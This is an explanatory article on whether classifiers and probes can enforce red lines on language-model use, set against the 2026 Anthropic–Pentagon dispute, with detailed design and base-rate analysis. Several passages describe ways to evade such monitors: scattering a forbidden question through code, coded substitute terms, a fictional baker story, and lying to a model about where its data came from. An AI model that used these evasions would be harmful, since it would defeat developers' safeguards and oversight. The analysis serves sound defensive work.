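# Can a classifier reliably enforce a red line on how a language model is used?

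## What is a red line on AI use, and why ask a classifier to enforce it?

Companies that build large language models publish rules on what customers may do with them. Some of these rules have exceptions, so a developer may allow a hospital or a police force something that it denies to the public. A red line is a use that the developer prohibits outright for every customer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both draw red lines at mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

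The developer makes the model, but often someone else, called the deployer, builds it into a system and operates that system. For example, an army that connects a language model to its intelligence databases is a deployer. The deployer knows what the system is for, while the developer has at best the text that passes through the model and the deployer's promise about how it will be used.

That text comes in exchanges, each consisting of a user's input and the model's response. A classifier is a second machine-learning model that scores a text, such as an exchange, for membership in a category, such as "instructions for making a weapon". When the score passes a threshold set by the developer, the software blocks the response, alerts a reviewer or adds a line to a log. The classifier is one part of the monitor, the whole system for watching how the model is used, which also includes the logs,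 the rules for action and the people who review flagged exchanges.

Developers also train the model to refuse some requests. These trained refusals, the classifiers and the monitoring around them make up the safety stack. Journalists sometimes use the term more broadly. Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) explained it as "a layered system of technical, policy, and human controls". The narrower, technical sense is closer to OpenAI's usage, because OpenAI lists its contract and staff separately from the stack.

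How much a classifier can do depends on where the evidence of a breach lies. Some red lines are content-defined, meaning that a breach is visible in the text. One example is a ban on giving instructions for making a chemical weapon. A chemist who reads the exchange can tell, without knowing the user's job or plans, whether the model gave such instructions.

A prohibition on strikes that no person approves is context-defined, meaning that whether it has been breached depends on facts outside the text. For example, a user might upload drone images and ask the model to rank forty vehicles by how likely each is to be a rocket launcher. If an officer must study the ranking and decide whether to fire, there is a human in the loop (a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect), and the use is allowed. If the deployer's software instead sends the top entry straight to a weapon, the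 deployer has crossed the line, even though the text of the exchange may be identical.

### The dispute of February and March 2026

A contract negotiation between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) raised the public question of whether software can enforce a red line defined by context. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, without Anthropic's exceptions.

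Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) kept two narrow exceptions. The first was fully autonomous weapons, meaning systems that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He considered current models too unreliable to power them, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical for defence, and he did not object to partially autonomous weapons such as those now used in Ukraine. The second was mass domestic surveillance; he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. His main example was data that the government can buy without a warrant, such as records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. He wrote that a powerful model can assemble these individually innocuous records into a comprehensive picture of any person's life.

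So each prohibited use closely resembles a permitted one. An analyst is allowed to ask a model to trace a foreign agent's contacts but not the contacts of everyone in Ohio, and the individual requests may differ by little more than the names.

Defence officials answered that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or rushing autonomous weapons into service. They objected to a private company dictating how the government may use AI for national security, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reported. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had meanwhile written to his staff that OpenAI's red lines were the same as Anthropic's. A source told Axios that OpenAI hoped to enforce them by continuing to improve its monitoring as it learned from real use, having researchers with security clearances track that use, and confining the models to the cloud.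 On 27 February President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Altman announced OpenAI's own deal with the department the same day.

Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. On 27 August a federal judge in California set one aside and, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, granted a permanent injunction. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority's reasoning is relevant to any developer that enforces its own limits. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped the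 model from performing tasks for government users; the dissenting judge replied that Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is a little more guarded, saying that such petitions are usually unlikely to succeed but that the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve the odds. The second designation stands until a court or the department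 changes it.

### What OpenAI's agreement relies on

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic rejected. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February and amended on 2 March, it argued that other safeguards would protect the same lines. It named three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI wrote that the way it deploys its models will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses these lines, partly by "running and updating classifiers".

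A classifier that catches some violations is useful, but to "verify" that a line has not been crossed, OpenAI must be able to treat the absence of alarms as evidence that no violation occurred. A silent smoke detector is good evidence that there is no fire only if it reliably goes off when there is one. For a classifier, this reliability is measured by the miss rate, the share of prohibited exchanges it fails to flag. OpenAI did not give a miss rate in the announcement or describe which categories its classifiers score or what happens after one of them flags an exchange.

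The classifiers do not stand alone, though. OpenAI listed several other safeguards:

- The models run only in the cloud, behind a safety stack over which OpenAI keeps "full discretion". The department gets no "guardrails off" models and none without safety training.
- OpenAI does not put its models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field, such as a computer aboard a drone, that could run a model locally.
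- The contract limits use for weapons and surveillance, in clauses narrower than the red lines themselves. The amendment of 2 March excludes intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through data that the government buys, and the department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".
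- OpenAI can terminate the contract if the department violates its terms, and existing US law applies throughout. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so that a later change would not loosen the limits.

"In the loop" has a weaker meaning in that list than in the debate over weapons. OpenAI wrote that its researchers would give additional assurance and help improve the systems over time. It did not claim that they approve individual uses before those uses take effect.

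The safeguards also cover the three lines unevenly. When OpenAI explained why its models could not power autonomous weapons, it cited the cloud-only deployment, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. When it explained why they could not serve mass surveillance, it cited the safety stack, the contract, the law and its staff, but not the cloud. Surveillance can run in a data centre, and so can automated decisions about people's benefits or travel, so these two lines depend more on the classifiers and the contract. OpenAI still wrote of both weapons and surveillance that "we are confident that this cannot happen".

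OpenAI expressed confidence in the safeguards before all the details were settled. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's policy work on US national security, said in the week after the announcement that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The parties had set aside three months of implementation to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms. The system OpenAI described was therefore at least partly still a plan, and nobody could yet have measured how well it works.

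### Amodei's objection

The sharpest criticism came from a competitor, Amodei, who called the OpenAI deal "safety theater" in a memo to his employees on 27 February. The Information published the memo on 4 March, and its *TITV Breaking News* (2026) covered it the same day. Much of the memo concerns Altman's conduct and the administration's motives, but it also contains a short technical argument relevant here, which The Decoder quotes at some length.

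Amodei wrote that a model cannot determine whether there is a human in the loop, whether the data it is given come from US citizens or foreigners, or whether a company's customers consented to share the data or somebody bought them "in sketchier ways". He added that refusals are unreliable and that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, are common. In this setting, he wrote, a jailbreak can be "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

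Someone who wants a recipe for a nerve agent has to disguise the request and still get the recipe, which may itself reveal the misuse. Someone who wants a model to analyse illegally obtained phone records has much less to hide. A false sentence at the top of the prompt, saying that the people in the file have agreed to take part in a study, makes the exchange look just like a permitted one.

Amodei was writing about the model that answers, whereas OpenAI's claim concerns the classifiers that check it. His argument also applies to any classifier whose only input is the exchange, since that classifier has no more information than the model did. It applies less well to a whole monitor, which can include the deployer's account details, logs of earlier exchanges or a reviewer who phones the customer, and these might supply some of the missing facts. The argument is also consistent with cases in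 which the text does reveal the context, as when a user pastes in the order that describes the whole operation.

Amodei wrote that approaches of this kind do not have "zero efficacy", but that for military applications they are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". The figure is his judgement, and he reported no test behind it. It is also unclear what the 20% refers to. It could be the share of violations that such safeguards catch, the share of safeguards that do anything at all, or simply a way of saying "not much". Amodei runs a rival of OpenAI and wrote the memo within hours of losing his place in the department to it. He has relevant experience, because Anthropic's own models had been in use on classified networks, and OpenAI has just as large a stake in the opposite answer. The memo's claims about what a text can reveal are more useful, because a reader can check them without trusting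 either side.

According to the memo, Palantir, the data-analysis contractor through which Anthropic had been serving US agencies, had also offered both companies a classifier or similar machine-learning system that would supposedly block certain applications. By Amodei's account, Palantir assumed that Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees, and that Anthropic needed something to placate them or to make "what is happening invisible to them". This is only one side's account of a commercial conversation. It is also not evidence about OpenAI's classifiers, because a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans told reporters that the company does not work with Palantir on its business with the department. However, it does point to a real risk that a company will buy a classifier for reassurance, whether or not it works.

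On 5 March, Amodei apologised "for the tone" of the memo and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). Nolan mentions no specific retraction of the technical argument, but after that apology it would be unfair to quote the 20% as Anthropic's settled estimate.

### Why automate the watching at all

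A developer who doubts classifiers could have people check exchanges instead, but a large deployment would need a lot of reviewers. Suppose a reviewer takes one minute per exchange and works eight hours a day. That reviewer can check 480 exchanges a day, so a deployment that produces a million a day would need more than 2,000 reviewers. It would need more if many inputs were files of several hundred pages, which take longer than a minute to review. In a classified deployment, every reviewer would also need a security clearance.

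Governments that monitor people's messages have long faced the same problem of scale. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes how a state can automatically search a large database for a dissident's name, and how the dissident can evade the search by leaving the name out. A language model removes that limit because it can search for meaning. It could give every citizen in the database a "presumed loyalty" score. A developer that wants to monitor its customers also needs a cheap way to read text at scale, and a classifier provides one.

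The other alternative is to monitor nothing and rely on the written rules. OpenAI accused unnamed competitors of roughly this, saying they had loosened their technical guardrails in national security work and relied on usage policies. Honest customers can learn from a usage policy where the line is, but the developer can't use it to detect dishonest ones. A classifier lets a small team of reviewers read only the few hundred exchanges that score highest each day. The reviewers will probably never see a violation that scores low, so this arrangement depends on how well the classifier ranks exchanges.

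Classification can go wrong in three ways. The classifier may misjudge an exchange that contains the evidence it needs, and so miss a violation or flag harmless work. The exchange may lack the deciding fact, such as who approves the strike or where the phone records came from, in which case even a classifier that reads the text perfectly can't tell whether the use crosses the line. Or a user who knows about the classifier may write the exchange to get past it.

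## How does a use-policy classifier decide?

The best-documented example is the system that guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Anthropic employees, describes how the system was built and how much computation it uses. OpenAI's announcement of its Pentagon deal contained no comparable description, so this section uses Anthropic's system to represent use-policy classifiers in general. It is a favourable case, because the line it guards is defined by the content of the text.

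### From a written rule to a trained classifier

The system starts from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the first version, gives examples for chemical weapons. Explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications are permitted, while acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals is prohibited. The permitted list reduces refusals of harmless requests. Without it, a classifier could do well in training by flagging anything that looks like chemistry.

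A classifier learns from labelled examples. Anthropic generates them because a developer can't wait for real users to ask enough questions about subjects such as nerve agents. A "helpful-only" language model, which Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, writes queries for the categories in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Software then produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and another model uses descriptions of old attacks to generate new ones. Anthropic also adds harmless text that it collects from contractors rather than from its users.

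Anthropic then fine-tunes a small language model on this collection, which means training an existing model further until it gives high scores to the prohibited examples and low scores to the permitted ones. The finished classifier contains whatever pattern separated the two sets of examples, not the rule itself, so if the model that wrote the examples misread a category, the classifier learns the same mistake. To change the rule, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

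The last step is to choose the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ran the classifiers from their experiments on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations. For the first version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false positives.

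Setting a threshold on ordinary traffic controls how many innocent users the classifier flags, but not how many violations it misses. A threshold that flags 0.1% of WildChat has the same effect on ordinary users whether the classifier catches 99% of violations or 40%. The developer has to measure the miss rate separately, on examples of real or simulated misuse. For chemical weapons, Anthropic could pay people to attack the system and count their successes. Doing the same for mass surveillance would first require a set of exchanges that everyone agrees count as mass surveillance.

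### Why the prompt and the response belong together

The first version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. Attackers found ways to divide the evidence between them. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program, then asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it, so the prompt classifier's input looks like ordinary code. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to use substitute terms, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous reagents, so the response classifier's input looks something like a recipe.

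Anthropic replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier and tested it without a separate response classifier. The exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes its response, the classifier reads each small batch of new tokens (words or pieces of words) together with everything before it. The key to the private vocabulary is usually in the prompt and the coded message is in the response, so a classifier that reads both can decode the message. It can also detect reconstruction attacks more easily, because the model often puts the fragments back together in its response.

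This required no new training method. Anthropic found that its existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. In tests with paid attackers, the rate of serious breaches fell by about half, although the old and new systems protected different Claude models. The computation required rose by half, because a larger model now had to process every response.

Reading both sides still can't supply a fact that neither text contains, such as where a set of phone records came from.

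### The probe

Running a second language model over every exchange is expensive. A probe is cheaper because it uses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. As Claude processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

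p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at one token, joined across all layers. W contains one weight for each activation, which training adjusts, and Wᵀψ is the weighted sum of the activations. The constant b shifts that sum up or down. The total inside the brackets is the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function σ converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 3 becomes 0.95 and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05.

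A probe that reads the model's activations takes very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model, with four billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. On a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, the probe performed almost as well as the classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

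A probe that scored each token by itself would raise many false alarms. The name of a nerve agent in a history lesson, for example, might raise the logit for one token even though the surrounding text is harmless. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so a single spike has little effect. Real instructions should produce high scores over many tokens in a row. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In live use, the software instead keeps a running average that moves part of the way towards each new logit, because this requires storing only one number.

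Training poses another difficulty. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token so that the software can stop a response halfway. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless question about solvents, and only one of them goes on to weapons. An ordinary training penalty treats the opening as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for an opening that is harmless in both. Anthropic's solution is to weight the penalty differently at each token:

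L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

In this formula, z̄ₜ is the smoothed logit at token t, and y is the label of the whole exchange, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the probe puts more probability on the wrong label. The weights wₜ come from a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with the largest number getting the largest share. The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are, and Anthropic set it to 1. If the smoothed logits at three tokens are −4, −4 and 3, the third token gets 99.8% of the weight.

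In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty and learn mainly from the passage that reveals the harm. In a harmless exchange, any confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight and a large penalty. This suits live use, where a single flag ends the response. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with and without smoothing and with and without weighting. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best.

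### Two stages

In the finished system the probe reads everything, but it does not block anything by itself. When its running average passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The user of a harmless exchange loses nothing from this second look, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it. The software then combines the two logits:

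final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The probe's score still counts in the final decision because the probe makes different mistakes from the larger classifier. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched the larger classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Averaging helps most when the errors differ, because one score can then offset the other's error. Averaging logits rather than probabilities also gives more influence to a very confident score. Raising a probability from 0.982 to 0.9997 barely changes an average of probabilities, but it doubles the logit from 4 to 8.

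The computing costs below are from Cunningham and colleagues, with the first version set at 100.

| System | What reads the exchange | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| First version | One classifier for prompts and a smaller one for responses | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for prompt and response together | 150 |
| Cascade without a probe | A small classifier reads everything, a larger one about 10% | 27.8 |
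| Production system | A probe reads everything, a larger classifier about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The production system uses about 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. Part of that reduction came from Anthropic's move to newer models and faster software, rather than from the design. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

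Because a cascade passes only high-scoring traffic to the larger classifier, no later stage can correct the mistake if the probe gives a violation a low score. About 94.5% of the traffic never reaches the larger classifier.

Google built a similar system for Gemini, aimed at requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds for the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model decides the cases in between. In the study, which covered only prompts, the language model read about 8% of them. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, though with wide error bars. Google's probe therefore decides the clearest cases by itself in both directions, whereas in Anthropic's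 system a high probe score always triggers a second check.

Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because the probes averaged scores across tokens. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token file have a logit of 5 and the rest have −5, the average is −4.98, so the dangerous passage barely changes the result. The researchers fixed much of this by using the highest-scoring token or short passage instead of the average. Long inputs matter for use policies because an intelligence analyst is more likely to upload a thousand pages of records than to type a two-line question.

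### One exchange, worked through

Suppose a user asks Claude to continue a fantasy story about a baker. The characters call one ingredient vanilla, but its description matches a restricted chemical, and the user asks how the baker refines it. The classifier gives the prompt alone a low score, and Claude begins to write.

Anthropic has not published its thresholds, so all of these numbers except the weights 0.55 and 0.45 are invented. The probe's running average moves one-fifth of the way towards each new logit. The software escalates when this average rises above −1 and blocks when the final logit rises above 1, a probability of 0.73.

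1. While Claude describes the bakery, the running average stays at −5, a probability of less than 1%.
2. A character mentions a poisonous spice, and that token has a logit of 4. The average moves from −5 to −3.2, which is still below −1, and sinks back over the next few words.
3. Claude starts on the refining steps, and three tokens in a row have a logit of 4. The average climbs from −5 to −3.2, then −1.8, then −0.6. The third token takes it over the threshold, and the software calls the larger classifier.
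4. The larger classifier reads the story, the description of the ingredient and the response so far, and gives a logit of 4.
5. The final logit is 0.55 × (−0.6) + 0.45 × 4 = 1.47, a probability of 0.81. This is above the blocking threshold, and the response stops in mid-sentence.

Now suppose a teacher asks how laboratories purify aspirin, and the discussion of solvents and filters produces the same probe scores. The larger classifier classifies the exchange as an ordinary lesson, with a logit of −3. The final logit is 0.55 × (−0.6) + 0.45 × (−3) = −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of 0.16, so the teacher gets the full answer.

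### How good probes can get

Each new model needs its own probe, because its activations differ from those of the last one. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, asked whether a developer can predict, before training a probe, how well it will work. They trained probes on 20 open models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples for each of six tasks. They measured error as the chance that a randomly chosen violating example scores lower than a randomly chosen permitted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 is perfect.

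Error fell steadily as the guarded models grew. In one family of models, on a task of telling true statements from false ones, it dropped from 0.18 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). Each doubling in size cut the error by about 14% in this family and by 7% to 24% in the others. Larger models also needed far fewer labeled examples to get halfway from guessing to their best performance, about 240 for the largest compared with about 8,200 for the smallest. Wu and Wei fitted these trends to a family's smaller models and predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

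The trend suggests that larger models should be easier to probe, which is good for monitoring in general. It is less encouraging for use policies, because it fitted worst on the one task of the six that involves judging whether a piece of content violates a policy clause. Wu and Wei suspect the labels are the cause, since they came from a mix of human votes, category lists and AI judges. If people and models disagree about what violates a clause, a better probe can't settle the disagreement. The error measure also averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a developer who can flag at most one exchange in a thousand cares only about the highest scores.

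A developer with many rules might want a separate probe for each, and *GateWatch* (2026) tested a design with 1,000 of them running at once. It also points out that ordinary probes spread each decision over so many activations that people can hardly interpret it. A customer who asks why the software blocked a response will get a score and a category name.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Another kind of classifier receives the rule itself as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, free to download, that take a written policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies and give a verdict. OpenAI contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which have to infer the policy from labelled examples. A developer can change the rule by editing the written policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) offers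 ready-made policies in this form.

This method seems well suited to a red line, since a developer could paste in the ban on autonomous weapons word for word, but its accuracy is hard to judge from the published scores. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6% when several policies applied at once. Safety Reasoner, the tool OpenAI uses internally, scored 52.2%. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right for that text. A classifier that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI did not say how many policies it used, so we don't know the accuracy on any single policy. We also don't know how often the models miss violations, which would matter more for a red line.

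OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. It also warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that differs from the policy the model was given. A reviewer should therefore not treat this reasoning as a reliable record of why the model reached its verdict.

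To save computing, OpenAI also works in stages. For biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out texts on the topic, and Safety Reasoner then reviews them. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because it covers more kinds of content and is a share of a different total. A topic filter saves computing when few users discuss the topic. On an intelligence agency's network, almost every exchange might concern people and their movements, so a filter for that topic would pass nearly all exchanges to the second stage.

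*LPG* (2026) tested whether such classifiers use the policy they are given. Removing the policy from the input of three models lowered their accuracy by 12 to 20 points, so the models do depend on it. *LPG* also shuffled the order of the rules without changing their wording, which shouldn't affect whether a use is allowed. One small model then gave consistent verdicts only about 80% of the time, compared with about 89% for a version that reasons before answering. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also found that models that reason did better, by 3–4% on policies written for a particular setting.

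*RePolicy* (2026) trains a small model to pick out the relevant rules from a library before it judges an AI agent's actions. Across six tests, the model was better on average at identifying unsafe behaviour than the systems it was compared with. The paper leaves open what such a model should do when two policies conflict. Government contracts can easily produce such conflicts, for example when one clause permits foreign intelligence work, another forbids domestic surveillance, and a single file includes people covered by each clause.

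*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies a hybrid in which the software adds a short instruction after the user's message, reads the model's activations with a probe, and then removes the instruction. The probe gets some of the benefit of a written task without the compute needed to run a second model.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest action after a flag is to stop the response. This can fail even when the classifier works. During tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a block works, the customer's software receives a normal reply with the stop reason "refusal" and the name of the policy area.

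The developer can also hand the request to a weaker model. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and therefore less useful to someone planning an attack. If users of Opus 5 turn off automatic switching, Anthropic pauses the flagged conversation instead. Switching to a weaker model suits dangers that come from a model's exceptional skill. It would do much less against surveillance, because a weaker model can also match names across phone records.

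Other actions apply to the account rather than the exchange. OpenAI may temporarily limit a customer's access to a model when their cybersecurity activity passes certain thresholds, while it reviews that activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that affected users of GPT-5.3-Codex could regain access by joining its Trusted Access programme. A developer can also let the exchange finish, have a person review the log later, and suspend the account if the reviewer finds misuse. OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner afterwards in some cases, so that users don't have to wait. An hour's delay may be acceptable when someone is compiling files on thousands of people over several weeks, but the review comes too late if the first answer directly helps someone make a weapon.

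All of these decisions draw on only three kinds of input. The first is text, which can include more than the latest message. Anthropic also checks memory, search results, files and content from connected services. The second is the model's activations, which the model computes from that text. The third is account data, such as whether OpenAI has approved the customer for cybersecurity work, or how many earlier requests its classifiers have flagged. If the text is identical when a model ranks vehicles for an officer to study and when it ranks them for a weapon to act on, the activations are identical too. Only the account data could distinguish the two uses, and within one army the account may also be the same.

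## What do small error rates mean across millions of queries?

Even when an exchange contains all the evidence a classifier needs, the classifier will sometimes misjudge it. The miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted exchanges it flags. A reviewer who opens a flagged exchange wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the classifier's precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are prohibited. Precision depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is prohibited.

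### From error rates to precision

Call the base rate r, the miss rate m and the false positive rate f, and suppose that customers send N exchanges. Of these, rN are prohibited, and the classifier catches a share 1 − m of them. The other (1 − r)N are permitted, and the classifier wrongly flags a share f of them. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

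precision = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easier to work with as odds, the number of correct flags for each wrong one:

odds that a flag is correct = r/(1 − r) × (1 − m)/f

The first factor is the odds, before the classifier reads an exchange, that the exchange is prohibited. The second is the number by which a flag multiplies those odds. For a classifier that catches 90% of violations and flags 0.05% of permitted exchanges, that number is 0.9/0.0005, or 1,800. A flag is therefore strong evidence, but if one exchange in a million is prohibited, only about one flag in 557 is correct.

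Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare the condition is. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagines a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If the software catches every intrusion and flags one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% are real. Missing some intrusions matters much less. With one in 100,000 harmless records flagged, 58% of alarms are real even if the software catches only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is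 the limiting factor for such systems.

He also asked how many false alarms a person will put up with. He knew of no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

### What Anthropic measured on live traffic

Sharma and colleagues ran the first Constitutional Classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and found that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The newer two-stage system flagged 0.05% of queries in the December 2025 shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored live traffic without interfering with it.

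The 0.38% and 0.05% figures aren't quite comparable, although Cunningham and colleagues present the drop as a large improvement. The first system covered only chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with new thresholds, it refused 0.073% of live traffic. Their exchange classifier on its own refused 0.038%, less than the final system's 0.05%. The final system's clearest gains were therefore in needing less computation and resisting attacks better.

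The 0.38% and 0.05% figures include correct refusals, so neither is a false positive rate. The share of traffic that a classifier flags is r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f, where r is the share of exchanges that are prohibited, m is the miss rate and f is the false positive rate. If prohibited exchanges are rare, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. Neither that figure nor a threshold set on ordinary traffic puts an upper limit on the miss rate.

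Nobody knows the miss rate on live traffic, because nobody has the true label of every exchange. Estimating it by sampling is impractical when violations are rare. Suppose one violation goes unflagged among ten million exchanges. A reviewer who checks 480 unflagged exchanges a day, 250 days a year, would need about 83 years to read them all. Developers can instead test a classifier on staged misuse. Sharma and colleagues' system stopped over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of training. That figure applies to the mix of attacks they built, and real misuse may be easier or harder to spot.

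### Two worked cases

Comparing a public chatbot with a military network shows the effect of the base rate. The traffic figures below are invented, and the classifier catches 90% of violations in every column.

| | Public service | Military network, 0.05% false positives | Military network, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges a day | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Prohibited | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
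| Correct flags | 9 | 900 | 900 |
| False flags | about 5,000 | about 50 | 4,950 |
| Missed violations | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.18% | 95% | 15% |

On the public service, nearly every flag is false. The classifier is still useful because it reduces the number of exchanges to review from ten million to about 5,000, which eleven reviewers can read in a day. Without it, the developer would need more than 20,000 reviewers.

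The same classifier has much higher precision in the middle column because one exchange in a hundred there is a violation. If only 10 of the 100,000 exchanges were violations, precision would fall to 15%.

The last column shows what happens if the false positive rate rises to 5% because permitted military work resembles prohibited work. Thirteen reviewers with security clearances would then have to read 5,850 flagged exchanges a day. With a 5% false positive rate and only 10 violations, precision would be back at 0.18%.

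### When permitted work resembles prohibited work

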